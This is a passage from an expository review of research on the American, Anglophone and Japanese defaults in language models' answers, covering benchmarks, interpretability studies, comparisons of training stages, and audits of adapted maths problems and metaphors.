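Suppose a model names four countries, with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The largest contributes 0.7 × 0.515, or 0.36 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.33 bits, so the entropy is 1.36 bits. The maximum for four countries is 2 bits, when each has 25%. Normalised entropy is the actual entropy divided by the maximum, which here is 1.36/2, or 0.68. This puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1, so researchers can compare a model that names 80 countries with one that names 120.

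The eight models had entropy scores between 0.40 and 0.59, well short of an even spread. Entropy in this test measures how concentrated the answers are, whichever country they favor, so a low score does not necessarily indicate foreign bias. Among the 24 languages, Arabic had the highest entropy, at 0.71, and Hausa, a West African language, had the lowest, at 0.10. Hausa scored low because nearly all the references were to countries where people speak Hausa, which is probably what a Hausa speaker would want. In Hausa, the models mentioned Japan only 30 times and the United States only 99 times.

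### Why one study points to America and the other to Japan

In LocQA, a model has to guess the user's location, because someone who asks for the emergency number wants the one that works where they are. In CROQ, the model is told to pick a place and need not consider where the user is. A teacher in Ohio who wants to describe an interesting traditional dance might well pick a Japanese one without supposing that anyone in the class is Japanese. LocQA is therefore better evidence of which facts and units a model will assume, while CROQ is better evidence of where it will look for an example.

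Each test also makes the other's main result hard to see. LocQA compares a response only with the American answer and the answers for places that use the question's language, so it would not record a preference for Japan if a model answered a Spanish question with a fact about Japan. CROQ leaves American references in English out of its comparison of foreign countries.

The two studies also cover different subjects, and their results come closest to agreeing where the subjects are similar. More than half of the LocQA questions concern the state and public services, where the American bias was strongest, while CROQ has many more questions about customs and the arts. In Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' breakdown by topic, the United States overtook Japan in geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place in politics and history.

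An experiment on legal and administrative questions helps separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the forced choice. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. With no further instruction, American-made models applied US rules in 29.2% of their English answers, and Chinese-made models did so in 16.1% of theirs. Most of the other answers compared several countries or kept to general principles.

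Wang and Suresh then told the models to give only their single best answer. The share of English answers that used US rules rose to 74.5% across all seven models. Having to give one answer therefore does not by itself make models choose Japan. The cultural subjects in CROQ, or its invitation to choose somewhere, must explain that choice. The result also suggests that a model can compare countries cautiously and still have a strong default, which appears once the user asks for a short answer.

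In Chinese, the single answers used China's rules 53.3% of the time and almost never American ones. The Chinese-made models used US rules in only 5.6% of answers, even in the condition where those rules were most common in Chinese. This looks milder than the American bias in LocQA, perhaps partly because Wang and Suresh put answers that compared several countries in a separate category, while LocQA counts any response that includes the American answer. For these two languages, at least, a model's default is better described as the largest country that uses the language than as the United States. This default does not help a Chinese speaker who lives in Germany and needs to know about German unemployment insurance.

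### What an English question already implies

If a model assumes that English speakers are in the United States, telling it that a user is there should change its answers very little. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested this with a description of a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. The study gave the description to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times in each of six languages, and each time the model recommended either an emergency room or an ordinary appointment.

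In English, the model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs. Adding that the patient was in the United States raised this to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was 6.7% when the patient was in Tokyo and zero when the patient was in Mumbai. In Japanese and Hindi, the model never recommended the emergency room until Wong added the American location, which raised the rates to 46.7% and 73.3%, respectively.

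This fits the idea that the model takes English as a sign of the United States and Japanese as a sign of Japan, but location cannot fully explain the result. With the same American location, the rate was 96.7% in Chinese and only 40% in English. The two rates should have been close if the model had just worked out where the patient was and applied that country's habits. Wong also tested only one set of symptoms on one model. Still, the experiment shows that the language of a question can change medical advice, since the model rated the symptoms as about equally severe in all six.

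The language of a prompt can affect which country a model assumes, even when the user has stated their nationality. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes a user whose profile says they are British, and who gets Shakespeare as an answer in English but Cervantes in Spanish.

Other researchers have looked for the default country in models' internal states. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 everyday situations based on documented customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands over a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. In Indonesia, according to the profile they used, the host puts it aside to open later. The researchers recorded the internal state of three open models just before each answer began, with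 and without the country named. Naming the United States changed that state least in all three models, as if the prompt had already named it.

The answers followed a similar pattern. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the customs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand more often than those of the other 70 countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. "Anglophone" may describe this default better than "American", since naming the other English-speaking countries also changed the internal state less than naming most countries did. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports much the same order for software that rewrites a user's request before generating a picture, with the United States closest to the default, followed by the United Kingdom.

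Arif and colleagues also found that, with no country named, the models picked the documented custom in 70% to 78% of questions with two options, but followed it in only 40% to 52% of answers in their own words. This may be because the options include putting a present aside, which a model might otherwise leave out. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model's defaults look milder than they are in conversation.

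### Who labels the answers

Most of these studies use a model judge because they collect too many replies to read by hand. CROQ, for example, has about 250,000. How far the judge can be trusted depends on what it has to decide. In CROQ it only had to find the country in a reply, and it was right in 98% of the 264 cases researchers checked. But those cases were in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, so the check is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy in languages such as Amharic or Assamese.

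LocQA's judge had to match answers across languages and tell whether a model recommended an answer or only mentioned it. It agreed with people on 92% of 80 judgments. A second judge from another company produced almost the same bias scores for the 32 models, so the result probably doesn't depend on one judge's quirks. The two judges could still share an error, particularly if both had learned to treat American answers as normal.

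For this reason, Wang and Suresh had one bilingual annotator label all 2,520 answers instead of using model judges. A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125. The label is a matter of opinion when an answer cites no law or agency but uses a term that is common in only one country. Labelling errors of this size could move a percentage by several points, but they are unlikely to turn 16% or 29% into 74.5%.

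### What a country leaves out

All these experiments use countries as a proxy for cultures, often a loose one. CROQ counts France as a home country for Basque, so answering a Basque question with a custom from Paris would count as local. Sundanese is the language of one part of Indonesia, and 79% of references in Sundanese were to countries where CROQ treats it as official. That figure does not show whether the models described Sundanese life or life in Jakarta.

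In LocQA, national answers work fairly well for currencies and emergency numbers, which governments set, but less well for the most common telephone greeting. Arif and colleagues take the customs in their test from one profile per country and treat them as tendencies, since people in the same country differ. A model could do well on all three tests and still give everyone in India the same Diwali example.

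### Questions that people really ask

People rarely type "What is the national currency?" into a chatbot, and probably nobody tells it to choose a place for itself. Prompts without context make a model's default country easier to see, but they also remove details that would help it identify the right one, such as a city that a real user might have mentioned earlier in the conversation.

In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 information requests that people had sent to chatbots in English, mostly on sensitive subjects such as health, money and law. They gave these requests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then used a model as a judge to check for answers that assumed American laws, institutions or customs when the question had given no reason to.

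It found them in about 9% of answers. That is lower than the figures from artificial prompts, but they aren't comparable, because many real questions have the same answer everywhere. A model has little reason to assume a country when asked for foods high in protein, but it can hardly answer "When was the first child labor law passed?" without assuming one. The 9% therefore measures how often users meet the problem, and the rate among questions that depend on location must be higher. The judge also missed about a quarter of the faults that human annotators had found across the study's criteria, so the true overall rate could be above 9%.

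Turning on web search did not solve the problem, and the rate across the three models rose to about 13%. The statistical test could detect only improvements, such as the one it found in Gemini, so it doesn't show whether the overall rise was more than chance. When a query names no country, a search engine also has to assume one to select which pages to return.

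## Comparisons of training stages: where the assumptions enter

Tests of finished models can't show when in training a preference for the United States or Japan arose. It could come from the web text, the exercises and exams that developers use, the way a model handles languages internally, or the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Researchers have evidence about each, but very few have varied one while holding the others fixed.

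### Uneven text

English makes up about 45% of a 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use for pre-training. Hindi, with 609 million speakers, makes up 0.19% of the text, and Hausa, with 94 million, makes up 0.0027%.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared each language's share of this text with the number of different countries their eight models named in that language. Across 24 languages, the rank correlation was 0.843, where 1 would mean that both measures put the languages in the same order. The linear correlation was only 0.498. English has seven times as much text as Russian, which has the second most, but the models named an average of 157 countries in English and 146 in Russian, so extra text seems to add less and less variety.

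These figures help explain why answers in small languages are narrow, but not why answers are American, since the models mentioned the United States least in languages with very little text, such as Assamese and Hausa. Part of the correlation may also come from failed replies, because fewer usable replies usually mean fewer countries. Of 10,560 replies in Hausa, 3,270 named no country.

A more direct method is to look for a model's answers in its training text. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) does this with OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text is public. Researchers asked the model about food and clothing in 110 cultures. It produced more memorised items for cultures that appear often in the text, and none for some that appear rarely. It also often produced extremely common items whichever culture the prompt named.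 This is closer to the baseball problem, since a reference can appear in an answer just because it is so common in the text.

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) compares how often names, foods and other items occur in Arabic and English web text with how well models handle them in a reading test. The models did best on items that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. They did worse on rarer items and on much more common ones, especially in Arabic.

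A model may also fail to learn which country a fact belongs to, because an article about the census often doesn't say whose census it is. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on the same English news, with and without labels for each article's web address, country and continent. They then gave each model the same multiple-choice question for two countries and checked whether its scores moved towards the right answer for each. Among models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), those trained with labels did this for 24.1% of questions, compared with 21.4% for those that were given the country only with the question. With 1 billion parameters, the rates were 7.8% and 6.0%. Labels helped, but model size made a much bigger difference. None of these models had instruction tuning, so the way developers present web text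 can affect how a model handles place before it is trained on example answers.

### American exercises and exams

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems widely used to test models, and many models have probably seen it in training. Most of its problems have American names, dollar prices and settings such as a baseball game. If models learn to reason partly from such problems, they should do worse when the same arithmetic is set in another country.

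*Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, foods and other references in 1,198 GSM8K problems with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname, and kept the numbers. Each of the 14 models tested had to get a problem right three times out of three for it to count as solved. The drop in accuracy ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) made versions for India, China, Japan, Korea and Africa as a whole. Llama 3.1 8B lost 13 points on the African version, while Google's Gemma 3 27B did slightly better on three of the five versions than on the original.

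Some of the lost accuracy may come from flaws in the new problems. In one original, Lisa and Peter sell boxes of chocolate bars. In the Pakistani version, two women sell "three and a half boxes of Sai bhaji", and the model has to work out how many Sai bhaji are in a box. Sai bhaji is a dish of spinach and lentils, which isn't counted by the piece. Karim and colleagues also report that models miscalculated when *jija*, which means a sister's husband, replaced "wife". That substitution changed the family relationship as well as the cultural reference.

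Few of the wrong answers were obviously cultural. Karim and colleagues sorted 18,887 of them, including those on the original problems. They found that 8.5% came from misreading a family relationship, a unit or a currency, and another 89% were ordinary errors of reasoning or arithmetic. In an example from Tomar and colleagues, Jim watches television for two hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week. Mixtral correctly calculated that he spends 36 hours on this in four weeks. When Jim became Li, the model answered 12 because it left out the "three times a week", a mistake that knowledge of China would not have prevented.

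Memorisation could explain this too. A model that has seen the original problem may lose accuracy after any change of wording, and Karim and colleagues cite an earlier test, GSM-Symbolic, in which results varied when only names and numbers changed. Neither study of cultural versions included a control version with different American names and foods. The drops in accuracy are therefore good evidence that models depend on familiar wording, but only weak evidence that they learned to reason in an American setting from American exercises.

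Exam scores can also influence models indirectly, because developers use them to choose between versions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers often translate to test models in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 200 annotators checked 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a culture, region or dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% (30 of 950 questions) in science and mathematics.

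Among the MMLU questions that Singh and colleagues identified as requiring regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Among questions about Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States. To answer one question, a model must identify the wrong statement about American voters. A team that raises its model's score on a Korean translation of MMLU may therefore have improved the model's knowledge of American elections. That would give developers a reason to keep American material in training, but Singh and colleagues did not test whether this material affects the examples a model chooses for Korean readers.

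### English inside the model

A model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. After the last layer, a fixed grid of numbers, U, converts the list into a score for every word or piece of a word in the vocabulary:

> scores = U h

The logit lens applies this conversion to the earlier layers as well, showing which word the model would produce if it stopped there. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) builds on 2024 work by Chris Wendler and colleagues. It applies the logit lens at every layer of a multilingual model and adds up the probabilities of synonyms in each of 13 languages.

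Suppose a model is completing a French sentence about a flower. If the middle layers favour "flower" and only the last favour *fleur*, the model seems to settle the meaning in something close to English and then translate it. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found this pattern for words that carry much of the meaning in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. They also tried steering, which means adding numbers to a model's internal state to push its output in a chosen direction. Steering worked better when they computed those numbers from English than from the language of the sentence.

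Large models may not all reason in English. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) hypothesizes that large models rely more on a separate internal space for each language. This could explain why a model gives different answers to the same question in different languages, which would be harder to explain if it did all its reasoning in English.

Even if a model reasons in something like English, its output need not be tailored to American readers. A middle layer can favour the word "breakfast" without favouring pancakes over rice porridge, and people in Lagos and London also use the word. The logit lens can also show only words from the model's vocabulary, so an idea may look English when the vocabulary has no single Hausa entry for it.

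Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, measured closeness to countries instead of languages. They ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through three open models and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal state into many features. People can interpret some of these features, such as one that responds to olives and olive oil. They kept the features that best predicted the country and averaged them into a profile for each country. Then they gave the models creative writing prompts that named no country and compared the models' internal states for the responses with these profiles.

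The closest profile was the United States for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. An even split would have given each country about 4.5%. However, the 22 countries included England and Scotland as well as the United Kingdom, but none in sub-Saharan Africa, so a story set in Nigeria had no suitable profile to match. GPT-4.1 also wrote about half of the statements, which may therefore reflect how the model portrays each country.

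The same features suggest that models have cultural information they don't use. When Khanuja and colleagues strengthened the features for a country, model judges often preferred the result to what the model wrote when a user only said where they were from. For the Gemma models, the researchers used autoencoders that others had trained on the base versions, and these autoencoders also worked on the tuned versions. Much of the cultural information was therefore probably present before instruction tuning, which leaves the question of whether tuning changes how readily a model uses it.

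### What changes during fine-tuning

Most companies publish only a finished model, or a base model and a finished one. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the versions in between for its OLMo models. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave these models the 1,320 English questions in CROQ, which make a model pick a place, and counted the countries in their answers at each training stage.

| Model | Stage | United States | Japan | Countries named | Normalised entropy |
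|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Base | 97 | 64 | 102 | 0.84 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 520 | 130 | 151 | 0.63 |
| | Final | 566 | 163 | 158 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Base | 216 | 61 | 88 | 0.77 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 390 | 361 | 151 | 0.65 |
| | Final | 368 | 221 | 161 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Base | 186 | 35 | 114 | 0.74 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 212 | 395 | 145 | 0.66 |
| | Final | 171 | 478 | 124 | 0.64 |

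Entropy always changed most during supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from this stage. But the models changed in different directions. OLMo-2-7B came to favour the United States, while Olmo-3-7B came to favour Japan and finished with fewer American references than it started with. A second model from the same Olmo 3 base, which Allen trained to reason at length, finished with 289 American references, compared with 171 for Olmo-3-7B. Since the two share a base, their later training must account for most of that difference.

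Research on opinions also suggests that assumptions enter through the example answers used in fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by a model. They then asked the models about subjects such as immigration. After training on WildChat, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After training on Alpaca, it rose by one point, and the model more often supported immigration. Later preference training usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets express much the same values.

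Fine-tuning can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on American survey questions, with answers typical of one group or another, such as Democrats or Republicans. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On the subjects covered in training, models trained on 70% Democratic answers typically gave Democratic answers more than 70% of the time. The effect was much weaker when models reasoned before they answered. If cultural references behave like opinions, which nobody has shown, a modest majority of American examples could produce a strong American default.

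Liu and colleagues also found that a model can pass its preferences to a second model trained on its answers, even when none of those answers concern opinions. Developers often have one model write training examples for another, as with Alpaca. A preference for Japan might have spread between companies this way, which would help explain why so many models share it.

### Is fine-tuning the main cause?

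The case looks weaker outside the OLMo family. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight other base models with their tuned versions, again only in English.

| Model | United States, base → tuned | Japan, base → tuned | Normalised entropy, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 144 → 391 | 164 → 407 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 194 → 333 | 237 → 417 | 0.79 → 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 317 → 217 | 124 → 269 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
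| Gemma 2 27B | 202 → 285 | 100 → 250 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 146 → 580 | 98 → 233 | 0.81 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 385 → 304 | 98 → 321 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 399 → 247 | 183 → 489 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 606 → 386 | 180 → 343 | 0.66 → 0.60 |

The counts support the paper's claim that tuning sharply increased references to Japan in every family, but not its claim that the same happened for the United States. References to the United States fell in four of the eight models, including all three versions of Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. References to China rose in all three, from 32 to 310 in the smallest. Entropy did not fall in Gemma 2 9B, although the paper says it fell in every model.

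The base models also answered a differently worded prompt. They can't reliably follow an instruction such as "Choose yourself the place", so the researchers showed them four sample questions with answers, and two of the answers named a country. This may have affected the replies in ways unrelated to culture. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave no usable country for 783 of the 1,320 questions. Its other 537 replies mentioned the twelve most common countries 1,221 times, or more than twice per reply, while the tuned version mentioned them 1,034 times in 1,307 replies. A model that lists several countries per reply tends to spread its references more evenly.

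To check the effect of the prompt, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave three tuned OLMo models the version with samples. The models still leaned towards the United States, Japan and India, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole change in that family. The researchers did not repeat the check with the other families.

A further problem is that the entropy scores are divided by a maximum that rises with the number of countries named, so naming more countries can lower the score. Gemma 2 27B named 80 countries before tuning and 154 after. If those counts set the maximum, its unnormalised entropy rose from about 4.9 bits (0.77 × log₂80) to about 5.3 bits (0.73 × log₂154). On this measure, the answers of Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo-2-32B became more varied after tuning, while those of the other models still became less varied.

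Tuning usually makes a model's answers more predictable on any subject, which would lower entropy even if the example answers had no cultural content. But this effect would not easily explain Japan's rise. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the United States led Japan by 317 to 124. If tuning had only made the most common answers more common, that lead should have grown, but in the tuned version Japan led by 269 to 217. Something in the later training probably favoured Japan.

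The preference for the United States is more likely to come from pre-training. The United States was already the most common country in six of these eight base models and in all the OLMo ones. However, tuning can influence base models too. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Qwen2.5's developers used instruction-tuned models to filter its pre-training text and to write some of it.

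Mor-Lan and colleagues used LocQA, a set of questions about facts that differ between countries, to compare base and tuned models in languages other than English. They gave both the same three sample questions, such as "What is 2+2?", with answers that are the same everywhere. Tuning increased the bias towards American answers in every model family they tested, but tended to reduce regional bias, the over- or under-representation of countries that share a language. Larger models had more American bias than smaller ones both before and after tuning, another sign that some of it comes from pre-training.

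Much of the increase seems to come from longer lists. Tuned models gave more answers per question, and the more this number rose, the more the American bias rose (r = 0.95). This is expected because LocQA counts an American answer even when it is one of several in a list. Longer lists can also include more of the smaller countries that share a language, which would explain the lower regional bias, although that correlation was weaker (r = 0.47) and could be due to chance. The added answers still favoured the United States.

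Other comparisons also suggest that the effect depends on the model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looks at cases where a user's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Tuning made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to follow the preference, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning strengthens distinctions that base models already make between cultures. But the base models scored only 0.51 to 0.55 on its scale, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 after tuning.

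Supervised fine-tuning is therefore a likely cause of the concentration on a few countries, and especially of the rise of Japan. The evidence that it is the main cause of American defaults is much weaker.

### What a controlled experiment would need

A better test would start with two base models that differ only in the source of their training text, such as American news and Indian news in English. Researchers would make four models by fine-tuning separate copies of each base on two sets of example answers, one with American references and one with Indian references. The two sets would have to match in subject, length and the number of options per answer. If fine-tuning matters more than pre-training, models fine-tuned on the same answers should behave more alike than models with the same base. The opposite result would suggest that pre-training matters more.

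Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a similar comparison for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They took two existing base models, fine-tuned each on its own data and on the other's, and repeated the training with three random seeds to measure chance variation. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues concluded the opposite about culture, but a model's reasoning habits and its choice of country may not arise at the same stage of training.

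Itzhak and colleagues considered it unrealistic to train new base models for such a test. Mukherjee and colleagues have since trained more than 30 small base models, including some trained without news from one of the four continents. Combining those models with the graded mixtures that Liu and colleagues used would show how much an American default grows with each extra tenth of American examples.

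The tests would also need to use the same prompt and settings at every stage, cover several languages, and count an American answer given alone separately from one given in a list. Even then, the results might not apply to the models people use. Mukherjee and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models were more than three times as able to change an answer depending on the country as their 1-billion-parameter models, and commercial models are far larger.

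## Audits of the examples and metaphors that models write

Researchers can audit a model without access to its training by collecting many of its answers and recording which names, foods, customs and comparisons appear in them. They usually ask the model for a translated exercise, a metaphor or a short story, often for a particular country.

### How models adapt a school problem

Suchdev and Lovato chose 60 English problems from GSM8K, a set of American school mathematics problems, that had plenty of names, foods, sports and similar details. They asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a primary school teacher in a particular country, translate each problem and adapt it for pupils there. The languages were Hindi, Punjabi and Bengali for India, Sindhi and Urdu for Pakistan, and Sicilian and standard Italian for Italy. They did not tell the models which details to change.

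This produced 1,260 adapted problems. The researchers had marked 309 details in the originals, and they tracked each one through all 21 combinations of language and model, for a total of 6,489 cases. Besides "localised" and "generalised", they used three other labels. "Preserved" meant that the model kept the detail, "type changed" meant that the detail became a different kind of thing, as when the "$" sign became the word "euro", and "missing" meant that it disappeared.

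All three models treated a detail in the same way 62.5% of the time, but they used the same wording in only 33.5% of cases. For example, the three models might change the name Sarah to Giulia, Sofia and Chiara in their Italian versions. Agreement on new local references must be lower than 33.5%, because models that all keep a detail unchanged agree automatically. Claude localised the most details, GPT-4.1 kept the most unchanged, and Gemini was the most likely to replace a detail with a different kind of thing.

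Because models differ in this way, a school that changes its chatbot also changes the people, food and places in its exercises. The differences aren't a fault in themselves, since three good teachers would also choose different names.

The models were much more consistent about which kinds of detail to change.

| Detail | Preserved | Localised |
|---|---|---|
| Currency names | 0% | 94% |
| Personal names | 4% | 96% |
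| Food items | 8% | 87% |
| Clothing | 33% | 58% |
| Units of measurement | 45% | 38% |
| Sports and games | 46% | 42% |
| Occupations | 52% | 30% |
| Roles such as "student" | 99% | 1% |

Suchdev and Lovato call this surface adaptation. They borrow the idea from the education writer Zaretta Hammond, who separates surface culture, such as food and dress, from deep culture, such as unspoken norms and views of the world. In their main example of what the models left unchanged, every model kept "third-graders", although Italian children of that age are in *terza elementare*, Pakistani children in Class 3 and Indian children in Standard 3. A school grade may not count as deep culture, but a pupil would notice the unfamiliar term at once.

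Keeping a detail is often right. An example adapted for readers in Lahore can keep a student as its subject and distances in kilometres, though miles need converting. The percentages therefore describe what models do and cannot be read as scores.

Some of the changes were plainly wrong. In the Urdu and Sindhi versions, models changed the holiday to Eid but kept the egg hunt. In the Bengali versions for India, models used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 currency cases (76.2%). In Hindi, they used Indian rupees every time.

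One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. This is less clearly a mistake than the taka, because Rabindranath Tagore, who came from Calcutta, wrote the words, and Bengali speakers in India may well know the song. More Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh than in India, so the models may have defaulted to the larger population, as Mor-Lan and colleagues found with questions about local facts, where models favored larger countries over smaller ones that share their language. The substitution occurred even though the prompt named the intended country.

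### How much variety adaptation removes

Suchdev and Lovato measured flattening by comparing the entropy of the English details with the entropy of what replaced them. Entropy is high when details are spread evenly over many options. It fell in all 21 combinations of language and model, by between 0.062 bits (Gemini in Sicilian) and 0.296 bits (Gemini in Hindi).

These averages look small because many kinds of detail hardly changed. Personal names lost 2.64 bits, far more than anything else. Each lost bit halves the number of equally common options, so a loss of 2.64 bits is like going from 50 names to eight. Life events lost 0.59 bits, meals and cooking methods lost 0.46, and clothing gained slightly. The overall result held after a correction for small samples, and the loss was too large to attribute to chance in 19 of the 21 combinations, all except Gemini's Italian and Sicilian versions.

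Some of the measured loss may be harmless. Entropy for currency fell by about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi but hardly at all in Hindi and Punjabi. If "$" and "dollars" both became "rupees" in the Pakistani versions, entropy would fall without harming pupils. Repeated names are harder to excuse, although the comparison is somewhat unfair. Many people wrote the GSM8K problems, while a single model produced each set of translations, probably without access to the names it had already used in other problems. A single teacher adapting 60 problems would repeat names too, and the study has no teacher-adapted set for comparison.

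The labelling also has limits. The main annotator is a native speaker of Urdu and Sindhi, and a second, a native Hindi speaker, checked a sample of 966 cases. They agreed on 91% of them, but neither knows Bengali, Italian or Sicilian. For those languages they relied on Google Translate and consulted colleagues about unclear cases. Suchdev and Lovato also used only one prompt, on models from mid-2025. A request for varied names might have produced quite different figures.

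### Seventeen clay pots

Naming a country can also narrow the range of metaphors. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ...". The prompts covered five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country. Twenty attempts at each combination gave 600 metaphors, all in English.

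To compare so many sentences, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow pointing in some direction, the angle between two arrows indicates how far apart the sentences are. Cosine distance puts this on a scale from 0 to 2:

> distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

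Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Each list in this study had 3,072 numbers. For the shorter lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1.

The prompt told the model to "avoid tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes". When no country was specified, metaphors for freedom had an average distance from one another of 0.228. The average was 0.076 for metaphors for death in China and 0.066 for those in India, because 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors were nearly identical descriptions of a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky. Most of the Chinese metaphors described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

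The clay pot is a real Indian image from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and any one of the 17 metaphors might please a reader who knows it. Together, though, they use a single philosophical tradition to represent a country that also has some 200 million Muslims. The model did better with other subjects. Its Indian metaphors for success, for example, included stepwells, handwoven cloth and years of musical training.

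Prompts that don't name a country can still produce answers with little variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in most metaphors for time, and it was even more common in the study they were re-examining, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They found a river in 90.2% of that study's 2,150 time metaphors, which came from 43 models. Some of those answers differ by only a few words and describe the river carrying moments away like leaves.

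### Is a metaphor with no country American?

Chang and colleagues also tested whether metaphors written for no particular country were closer to the American ones than to the others. For each concept, they averaged the positions of the 20 metaphors in each group and compared the distances from the unspecified group's average to the countries' averages. The table shows which country the unspecified group was closer to, where the difference was statistically significant.

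| Concept | US or Japan? | US or China? | US or India? | US or Brazil? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Unclear | Unclear | US | US |
| Death | Unclear | US | US | US |
| Success | Japan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Family | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Freedom | Unclear | Unclear | US | Brazil |

The United States was closer in 6 of the 20 comparisons, the other country in 2, and 12 showed no clear difference. Three of the eight clear results, including both in which the other country was closer, only just met the usual standard of significance, which one or two comparisons in 20 would meet by chance. The five stronger results all concern time and death.

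Even those five can be read another way. India's metaphors for death are distant mostly because they use a clay pot, and almost any metaphor without a pot would be far from them. The unspecified and American groups may be close together because both are general, rather than because the unspecified ones are American. Chang and colleagues noticed that metaphors with no country specified were often poetic but not tied to any one culture's symbols. They conclude that the model expresses a dominant Western way of thinking in local terms. The clay pot does not fit that conclusion very well, since the idea behind it is Indian too. Their results are better evidence of flattening than of a US default.

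Testing one model in English does not show whether other models would also choose the clay pot, or what the same model would write in Hindi or Portuguese. Language may matter a good deal. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Claude explained neural networks in Romanian by comparing them to learning to recognise wines, and in French by comparing them to estimating the price of a flat. The study ran each prompt only three times per language, which is too few to show whether wine tasting is a recurring choice in Romanian, as the clay pot is in English.

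### Local items against Western ones

A simpler way to audit a model is to list items that belong to different cultures and see which it favours. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (*Having Beer after Prayer?*, 2023) did this for Arabic with a test called CAMeL. They collected 20,368 names, dishes, drinks, clothes, places and other items, each Arab or Western. They also took 628 sentences from Twitter posts and removed one item from each. In one sentence, the writer boasts of their Arab cooking and says what they made today, so only an Arab dish belongs in the gap.

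Their Cultural Bias Score compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two kinds of item:

> score = pairs in which the Western item is more probable / all pairs

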